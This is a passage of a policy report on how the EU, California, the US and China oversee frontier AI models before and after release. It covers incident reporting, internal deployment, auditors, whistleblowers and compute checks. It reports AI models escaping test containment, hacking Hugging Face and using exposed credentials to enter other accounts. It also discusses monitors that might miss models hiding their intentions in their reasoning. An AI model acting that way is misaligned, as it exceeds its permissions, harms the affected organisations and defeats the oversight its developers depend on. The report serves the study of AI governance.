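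Companies cannot report incidents they do not know about, so a reporting deadline has to start when the company discovers the incident. As a result, a company with poor monitoring has fewer reports to file than a careful one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for doing so. It also lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state, so the Philadelphia police could have filed a report if they had known that an AI model wrote the tip.

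Neither the Code nor California law requires incident reports to include the date the developer discovered the incident. Adding it would take almost no effort. Regulators could then compare how long each company takes to notice its own models' behaviour, and ask any company that regularly took two months to explain the delay.

### What the reporting systems have received

As of early December 2026, none of the governments had published a count of reports about frontier models. California's emergency office has to produce summaries from 1 January 2027. The Commission has confirmed individual reports when journalists asked, but according to Uuk, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. If the reporting duty had worked as intended, officials would already have known most of the answers.

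The public record is larger but uneven. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has a summary written by AI and carries a notice that the entry should not be treated as the OECD's official view. Such a monitor can help researchers find cases, but it has no access to companies' internal logs.

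Any official count will also depend on what companies treat as a separate incident. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. A company could count these as one incident, five, or more. The Code also allows a company to combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period.

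### Confidential or public reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The annual summary must be anonymized and aggregated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have once the emergency office receives it.

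There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report filed within five days may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help other attackers. Companies may also report more freely if they don't expect a headline or a lawsuit. The Commission takes a similar view of its rules for high-risk systems, under which filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

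But when a developer reports an incident confidentially to a regulator, the next victim gets no warning. The EU and California rules require developers to report to public bodies, but do not themselves require them to tell an organisation that their model broke into it. Other laboratories also need to know how an agent escaped, because they run similar tests. Outsiders, rather than OpenAI, first brought the wiki and RubyGems cases to public attention. Without them, only the company and perhaps a few officials could have asked why there was no formal report.

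Most of the conflict is about timing. Hugging Face published its notice within a week of the break-in. OpenAI released a full technical report 37 days after linking its models to the attack, and by then it had told the software vendor about the flaws. OpenAI also announced a framework for faster disclosure on 16 September and described further cases of misaligned behaviour. A regulator could receive the first report in confidence and publish a version naming the developer once the affected companies had fixed the flaws, or after 90 days at the latest.

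California's anonymous summary is a poor substitute because so few companies train frontier models. Any detail that made an entry on the July attack useful would also identify OpenAI. Without such details, readers would learn only that one incident had occurred at one developer.

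## Models in training and in internal use

Most of the rules on testing and disclosure take effect around a model's release, but by then its developer has had a working version for weeks or months. During that time, staff test the model, improve it and use it in their own research, which is called internal deployment, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model for internal use only, so a check at release would not have covered it.

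### What can go wrong before release

Thieves can steal a model before its training ends, because developers save copies of the weights along the way. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. An unfinished copy may be less capable than the final model, but it may also lack the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

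Models can also act outside their test environments, as several did in 2026. Their effect on AI research is harder for outsiders to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment is "upstream" of anything the public receives, because companies use their best models to speed up research and improve training. A fault in an internal model could therefore affect its successors. For example, if a model wrote faulty safety tests for its successor, the company might release the successor based on bad evidence.

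On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control over AI, recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI), and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

A model can also produce dangerous knowledge without leaving its developer's systems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch is unlikely to be enough and organisations will have to change algorithms.

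NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are already available as replacements. They use different mathematics, and the discoveries do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to adopt the standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm or disclosed their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Keeping the methods secret is sensible, but without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

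On 2 December, the NSA issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both assessments could be true if an attack is possible but few people yet know how to carry it out.

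An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, but officials who followed this work would have had four months' notice that models were becoming good at breaking codes.

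None of the AI rules in the EU, the United States or China clearly required the companies to report the December findings. The incident rules mostly apply when there is harm or a security breach, whereas here researchers had deliberately given models a problem and the models had solved it. The US government learned of the weaknesses because two companies looked for them and chose to tell it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

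OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day.

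The break-in was one reason for the pause, and an upcoming model called Astra was the other. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its voluntary safety policy, *Preparedness Framework v2*. The policy requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

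OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the first flag. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first flag. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it covers.

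The investigators read whatever reasoning the model writes down, but that reasoning may not reflect the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

About a month after OpenAI described these measures, a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs offline, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

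OpenAI deserves some credit for making these costly decisions and telling the public. But it decided for itself when the danger justified a pause and when it was safe to resume. Another company could have carried on, and outsiders might never have known there was a decision to make.

### The research exemption in the EU

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used in research, development or prototyping. Read alone, these provisions would stop the AI Office from supervising a model until its developer offered it to someone in the EU.

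Other parts of the Act suggest an earlier start. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before a training run begins. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, refer to a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines define that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during the lifecycle.

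Some lawyers nevertheless think that the research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Their reading has a good basis in the text, because the articles of an EU law are binding, while recitals only help to interpret them and Commission guidelines do not bind a court. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. He told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that experts had not yet agreed how far the office could use its powers before a model's release.

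The Commission disagrees, but it has given two different answers. In September it told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October a Commission official took a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* relayed the official's comments from Euronews.

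Under the September position, the AI Office could ask how a developer contains its models before anything goes wrong, but under the October position it would have to wait until a model escaped.

The October position is also harder to defend from the text of the Act. A model that breaks into a company's servers may affect the market, but nobody has supplied it to a customer. The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent breaking out of a laboratory does not fit that definition well.

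The September position is more convincing for a model that the developer intends to sell, because a duty to manage risks from development would achieve little if it began only when development was over. The position is much weaker for a research model that will never leave the company. One recital says that the duties should not apply to models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. This exemption might or might not cover a model that helps write the code for its developer's next chatbot.

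According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Both companies have other models on the EU market, so the office can ask about their security without first deciding whether the Act covered the models that escaped.

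It would have to settle that question before penalising them for the escapes themselves. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases could open that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the companies challenged the result, the EU's courts could decide how far the exemption extends. Legislators could also amend the exemption to exclude any model above the compute threshold, which would still leave nearly all academic research exempt.

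### California's confidential summaries

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the report required at release. But large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

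The office must keep the summaries confidential and restrict them to staff who need to see them. The summaries give California's officials information about unreleased models that the public does not have and that no federal law requires developers to report.

The information could still arrive late. If a developer files a summary on 30 June and finds on 7 August that a model in internal use can attack well-protected networks, the next summary on a quarterly schedule is not due until 30 September, 54 days later. The developer might have released the model by then. The summary might also contain little more than the developer's conclusion that the risk was acceptable. SB 53 does not let the emergency office demand the underlying test results or order the developer to stop using the model.

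The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves further gaps. It covers a model that escapes its developer's control, but not one that speeds up AI research. It probably also excludes a researcher's use of a model to break a cipher, since the model would be working under human supervision. The framework OpenAI wrote for California and the EU is even narrower. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

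### China and the US federal government

China's exemption is broader than the EU's. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company could use a frontier model internally, or offer it only to customers abroad, without filing it with the CAC. Ethics reviews can begin earlier, but the organisation's own committee normally does the first review. Officials may learn more through informal contact with developers, but the published rules do not guarantee it.

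The US federal government does not require companies to report models that are in training or in internal use. A company that plans to use a model only internally has little reason to ask whether the June 2026 order covers that model. President Biden's reporting plan would have covered training runs regardless of what the company intended to do with the model.

The table shows what a developer would have to tell each government about a frontier model that it has not released.

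| | During training | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice of a run above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer intends to offer the model in the EU | Disputed; purely internal models are probably exempt |
| California | Nothing about a particular run | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months, from large developers |
| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing |
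| China | No filing; some projects need an ethics review | No filing, if the service is not open to the domestic public |

### Proposals for governing internal deployment

Researchers raised this problem before the incidents of 2026. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) described two main dangers. A company could put a model with unintended goals to work on AI research and gradually lose control of the process, or a company or a few people inside it could use systems that nobody else has to gain power unnoticed. Stix and Pistillo examined more than 20 legal texts and found language that could cover internal deployment, but only under specific interpretations. A regulator that has to rely on such an interpretation can end up in a dispute, as happened in Brussels.

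They want companies to extend their safety policies to internal models, decide who may use each model and for what, and set up internal bodies to supervise that use. Companies would also share some information with governments and plan jointly with them for emergencies. Companies could take several of these steps without a new law, but they would face no penalty for skipping them unless a government made them compulsory.

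*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three problems with the rules themselves. The line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so a company can call a model an experiment even when the model does daily work. Assessments happen at fixed times, while internal models keep changing. Regulators also depend on companies for information that regulators cannot obtain themselves.

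The second problem is that a model can change significantly between reports. A model that was safe to use in March might by May have been trained further, gained access to the company's code and been allowed to run experiments without approval. A quarterly report could miss all three changes. It would probably be better to require a report when something important changes, such as a test result above a danger threshold or a major new permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report on Astra soon after 7 August, when it first thought the model might be critical.

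OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for common transparency rules, stronger public bodies to evaluate models before deployment, and government help with monitoring and coordination among laboratories. But an evaluation shortly before public release would still come too late for a model that the company had already used internally for months.

### The case against early reporting

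Developers have good reasons to be wary of telling governments about unfinished models. A description of a training run can reveal how much computing power a developer has, when it might release its next product, and perhaps a method its rivals lack. Reporting also takes time from the engineers who understand the model best. If developers had to report every experiment, they could spend more effort on paperwork than on safety.

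Theft is a more serious worry, because a government database of what unreleased models can do, where companies keep them and how they protect them would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The cryptography findings are an extreme case, since a full technical report on them could have taught a thief how to attack the systems the companies were trying to protect.

Most of these objections are to detailed reports, and an overseer could start with much less. For the cryptography findings, officials would need to know quickly that a serious weakness existed, which systems it affected, how many people knew about it and what the company was doing to contain it, but the first notice could leave out the full method. For a training run, officials would learn little about how the model works from the compute estimate that the EU already requires. They could read more sensitive material at the company's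 offices and leave without a copy.

A high compute threshold would spare most researchers the burden, as long as the rule also exempted the largest companies' small experiments, which far outnumber their large runs.

Reporting rules could, however, discourage companies from testing for dangers, because a company that must report every alarming result can reduce its obligations by running fewer tests. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' ability to break codes so that defenders have time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A reporting duty would therefore need to come with a minimum set of tests for the most capable models, so that companies could not avoid reporting by testing less.

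## Checking developers' statements through auditors, whistleblowers and compute records

In all three systems, most of what officials know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. The EU's AI Office receives a compute estimate and a model report, both prepared by the developer. California gets summaries of the developer's own risk assessments, and Chinese developers write the questions for their own safety assessments. CAISI's tests give the US government some independent evidence, mainly about a model's abilities and much less about how the company trained the model or guards it.

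A developer can mislead officials without lying, because it may not know what happened. The scale of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, became clear only after METR investigated it. To check a company's account, officials need evidence that the company does not control. This evidence could come from an outside auditor, an employee or the records of the computers that trained the model.

### The text of the White House accord

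The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main American attempt to bring in outside auditors. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the document, which is a page or two long and titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though both joined the 2023 commitments and the EU's Code of Practice.

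Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
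2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Large banks organise their risk control in much the same way. Unlike most binding rules, the accord also covers models in training. But none of the four layers requires a company to send a report to the government or publish one.

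### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, and the job of getting them fell to the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

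On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
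| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. Auditors can use that month to plan, but they cannot test the controls against standards that have not been settled. The board committees are due to meet by the day the standards are due, so they will probably have no finished audit to read. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also commit less firmly to the board meetings than to the auditors, since they only "will aim to" hold the meetings.

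### What an accord audit would check

The most important phrase in the accord is "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer chooses to monitor one in four of its internal test runs. The auditor samples the monitored runs, finds that the monitoring worked every time and issues a clean report. If an agent then escapes during an unmonitored run, the report is still accurate. The example is realistic, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not monitor every run in which its models used tools. A useful audit would also have to judge whether the controls were good enough, using a standard that doesn't come from the company.

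The accord leaves the choice of auditor open too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its biggest risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the accord's wording supports her criticism. O'Brien and Miller noted a similar gap in their report on the 2023 commitments, which called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do it.

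Companies hire their own auditors, so a lenient auditor has a commercial advantage over a strict one. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Desai argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, and independent review of audit quality. She points to a new service from the AICPA (the American accountants' association) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents), which combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Retesting makes sense for a product that changes so often, but the service would need substantial adaptation before it could show whether a laboratory can contain a model in training.

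The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law may make it slightly easier to enforce. A company that announced an audit it had never commissioned could face a federal case for deceiving the public, and California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who might sit on it.

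### The argument for a voluntary start

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. One advantage is speed. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas New York's frontier law will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature first passed it.

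Supporters disagree about what should come next. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

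The better argument for waiting to legislate is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. A law passed now could lock in a poor method for years, whereas six companies with different auditors could try several methods and let Congress copy the best. Congress would need published results to compare the methods, but the accord does not require any. The companies could fix this themselves by publishing each auditor's name, scope, criteria and main findings.

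The companies also have a commercial reason to want credible audits. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the companies' case at the signing, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." But until something goes wrong, a shallow audit earns them nearly as much trust as a thorough one.

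### External evaluators under the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding on this point than the accord. Its outside evaluators test the model itself, and their reports go to the AI Office as part of the model report. The Code also requires the evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing for, technical skill and adequate information security.

The developer still chooses the evaluator and can sometimes do without one. The Code exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It also excuses a company that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible while few people can do the work, but a company could qualify more easily by offering poor terms. The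 AI Office should ask to see any offers that evaluators turned down.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and must not take legal action against them for good-faith testing. These evaluators can look for problems that the developer did not hire anyone to look for.

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

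### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders work within the company, which no law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

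*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company can read internal messages, talk to the engineers and see unreported tests. This access matters most for questions the evaluator could not answer through an API, such as whether managers ignored staff warnings. The evaluation's scope is also crucial, because an evaluator who examines a model's alignment but not the security of the training cluster may never see evidence that the model escaped.

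A right to redact also gives the company some influence over the result, even when it uses the right honestly. Suppose an evaluator reports that a monitoring system missed 30% of staged escapes because of a particular flaw. The company could fairly remove the description of the flaw. If it also removed the 30% figure, readers would not learn how often the system failed. The evaluator could guard against this by stating in the published version how much the company removed and whether the removals changed the conclusion.

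The field of assessors is small, and METR now works inside two rival companies. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so OpenAI's main competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. Audit rules normally require firms to disclose such ties, though neither shows bias. The companies created these arrangements, so they can presumably end them.

### How far the comparison with accountants and bank examiners goes

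Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large American banks. The accord's auditors are more like accountants. The table compares the two.

| | Who chooses them | What they examine | Who gets the findings | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord auditor | The company | Whether its controls work as intended | A board committee | Not specified |
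| Evaluator under the EU Code | The company | The model's systemic risks | AI Office, in the model report | May shorten the public summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Company and models, with employee-like access | The public, if METR publishes | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each | An agreed scope | The public, if they publish | Redactions, and requests for delay |
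| Auditor of a listed US company | The board's audit committee | Accounts, against public standards | Shareholders and the public | Nothing in the auditor's opinion |
| Bank examiner | The government | Safety of the bank and compliance with the law | The regulator and the bank | Nothing |

An audit can be worth having even if the audited company pays for it, as companies do for financial audits. Rules protect those audits, and Congress strengthened them after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In a single year, Arthur Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. A 2002 law banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a public board, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms and write auditing standards. *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input* (Umesh,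 2026) reports that the board revised its standards agenda this autumn. Frontier AI has no public board that inspects auditors and writes standards for them.

Regulators can later relax such rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission plans to ease some of those it adopted after Enron, and accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that depend on them, according to Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*.

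Even with good rules, an AI auditor would have a harder job than a financial auditor. A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but no third party can confirm that a model will refuse a dangerous request next month. A developer may also retrain its model the week after the audit, whereas financial accounts cover a year that has already ended.

The comparison with bank examiners also fails, because examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that somebody acts. It does give the public more information, since examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

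### Whistleblowers in California and the EU

Employees may know things that no auditor thought to ask about. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unclear whether any regulator knew of the warnings before the newspaper made them public.

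Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting concerns, or to prevent such reports by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous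 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection is narrow because it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected violations of the law, so it offers little help when a company does something dangerous but legal, such as ignoring its accord auditor.

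The EU protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, under its general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted online channel where anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can report a suspected breach, anonymously and in any official EU language. The office can send follow-up questions through the same channel.

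But most employees of the leading Western laboratories work in the United States, and the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco who was fired for writing to the EU's AI Office might have no recourse in a European court. SB 53 might not help either, because its list of recipients for protected reports does not include foreign regulators. Signatories to the Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, so the engineer's best protection could be the employer's voluntary promise. California could protect such reports by adding the AI Office to SB 53's list.

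China's 2023 measures on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about a service but contain no protection for a developer's staff.

No report made through the Californian or European channels appears to have become public by early December 2026. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports.

### What compute records could confirm

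Training compute should be the easiest of a developer's claims to check, because a large run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its cloud company's records show that it rented 16,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster performed

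16,000 × (5.2 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about five times the declared figure, but the gap does not prove that the developer lied. It may have used the rest for experiments, failed runs or serving customers. To find out, inspectors would need the logs that show which job ran on which chips.

The same records show that the developer stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if every chip had run at its theoretical peak, typically about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the cluster could not have performed more than about 8.3 × 10^25 operations. Compute records are therefore better at confirming that a developer stayed below a threshold than at proving that it lied. They work only if inspectors know about every cluster the developer used and which number format it trained in, since 8-bit numbers can roughly double the peak.

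A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, of what kind and for how long, usually without seeing the customer's data or code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) therefore proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries. This works less well for Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in data centres they own. There, inspectors would have to check chip suppliers' invoices or the electricity supply. The cluster in the example would draw about 22 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the largest data centres from satellite images and building permits, but the images cannot show what the chips are computing.

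More ambitious schemes would check the training itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights. An inspector could take one snapshot, rerun a short stretch of training with the data the developer says it used, and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. A developer that had hidden part of the run would struggle to produce a consistent series. The inspector would need secure access to the data and weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

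In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that governments could eventually verify AI agreements by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. However, many of the technologies did not exist yet or lacked serious testing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. The software could help catch smugglers, but it would not show whether a chip had been used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

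No government appears to check compute claims routinely, mainly for legal reasons. The United States never finalised the rules that would have let it compare developers' reports with those from cluster owners. The AI Act lets the Commission request information from a model's provider but gives it no matching power over an unrelated cloud company. China has no compute threshold to enforce. Cloud companies also promise their customers confidentiality.

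The open letter to EU leaders in November asked for the capacity to verify compute claims, as Uuk reported. The AI Office could start without new technology by asking for invoices and job logs whenever a provider's estimate falls near 10^25. It would do better to get these records from the cloud company than from the developer. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, accepted documents from the company and a trustee for years instead of asking the bank directly, and in 2020 €1.9 billion turned out not to exist. A developer could authorise its cloud company to send the records to the AI Office, just as companies authorise their banks to confirm balances to an auditor.

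## Powers, staff and the enforcement record so far

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had legal powers to make companies fix the problems it finds, but by 6 December its only known formal step was to ask questions. The US federal government has no such law for frontier models, but it has used laws written for other purposes to put heavy pressure on developers. China can shut down services offered to the public and often shuts down small ones, though no public case concerns the dangers specific to frontier models.

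### The EU's enforcement powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. The office's first demands were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes. In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, as long as anything it does send is accurate. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Refusing a request or giving misleading answers is punishable by itself, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

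If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. Article 93 then lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The office has announced no evaluation, so the Commission probably cannot use that power yet. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the office. The Commission can make these legally binding and take no further action, a procedure that Christoph compares to settlements in competition cases.

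The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for every breach at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. This may come from confusion with Article 99, which has similar figures for giving misleading information to national authorities.

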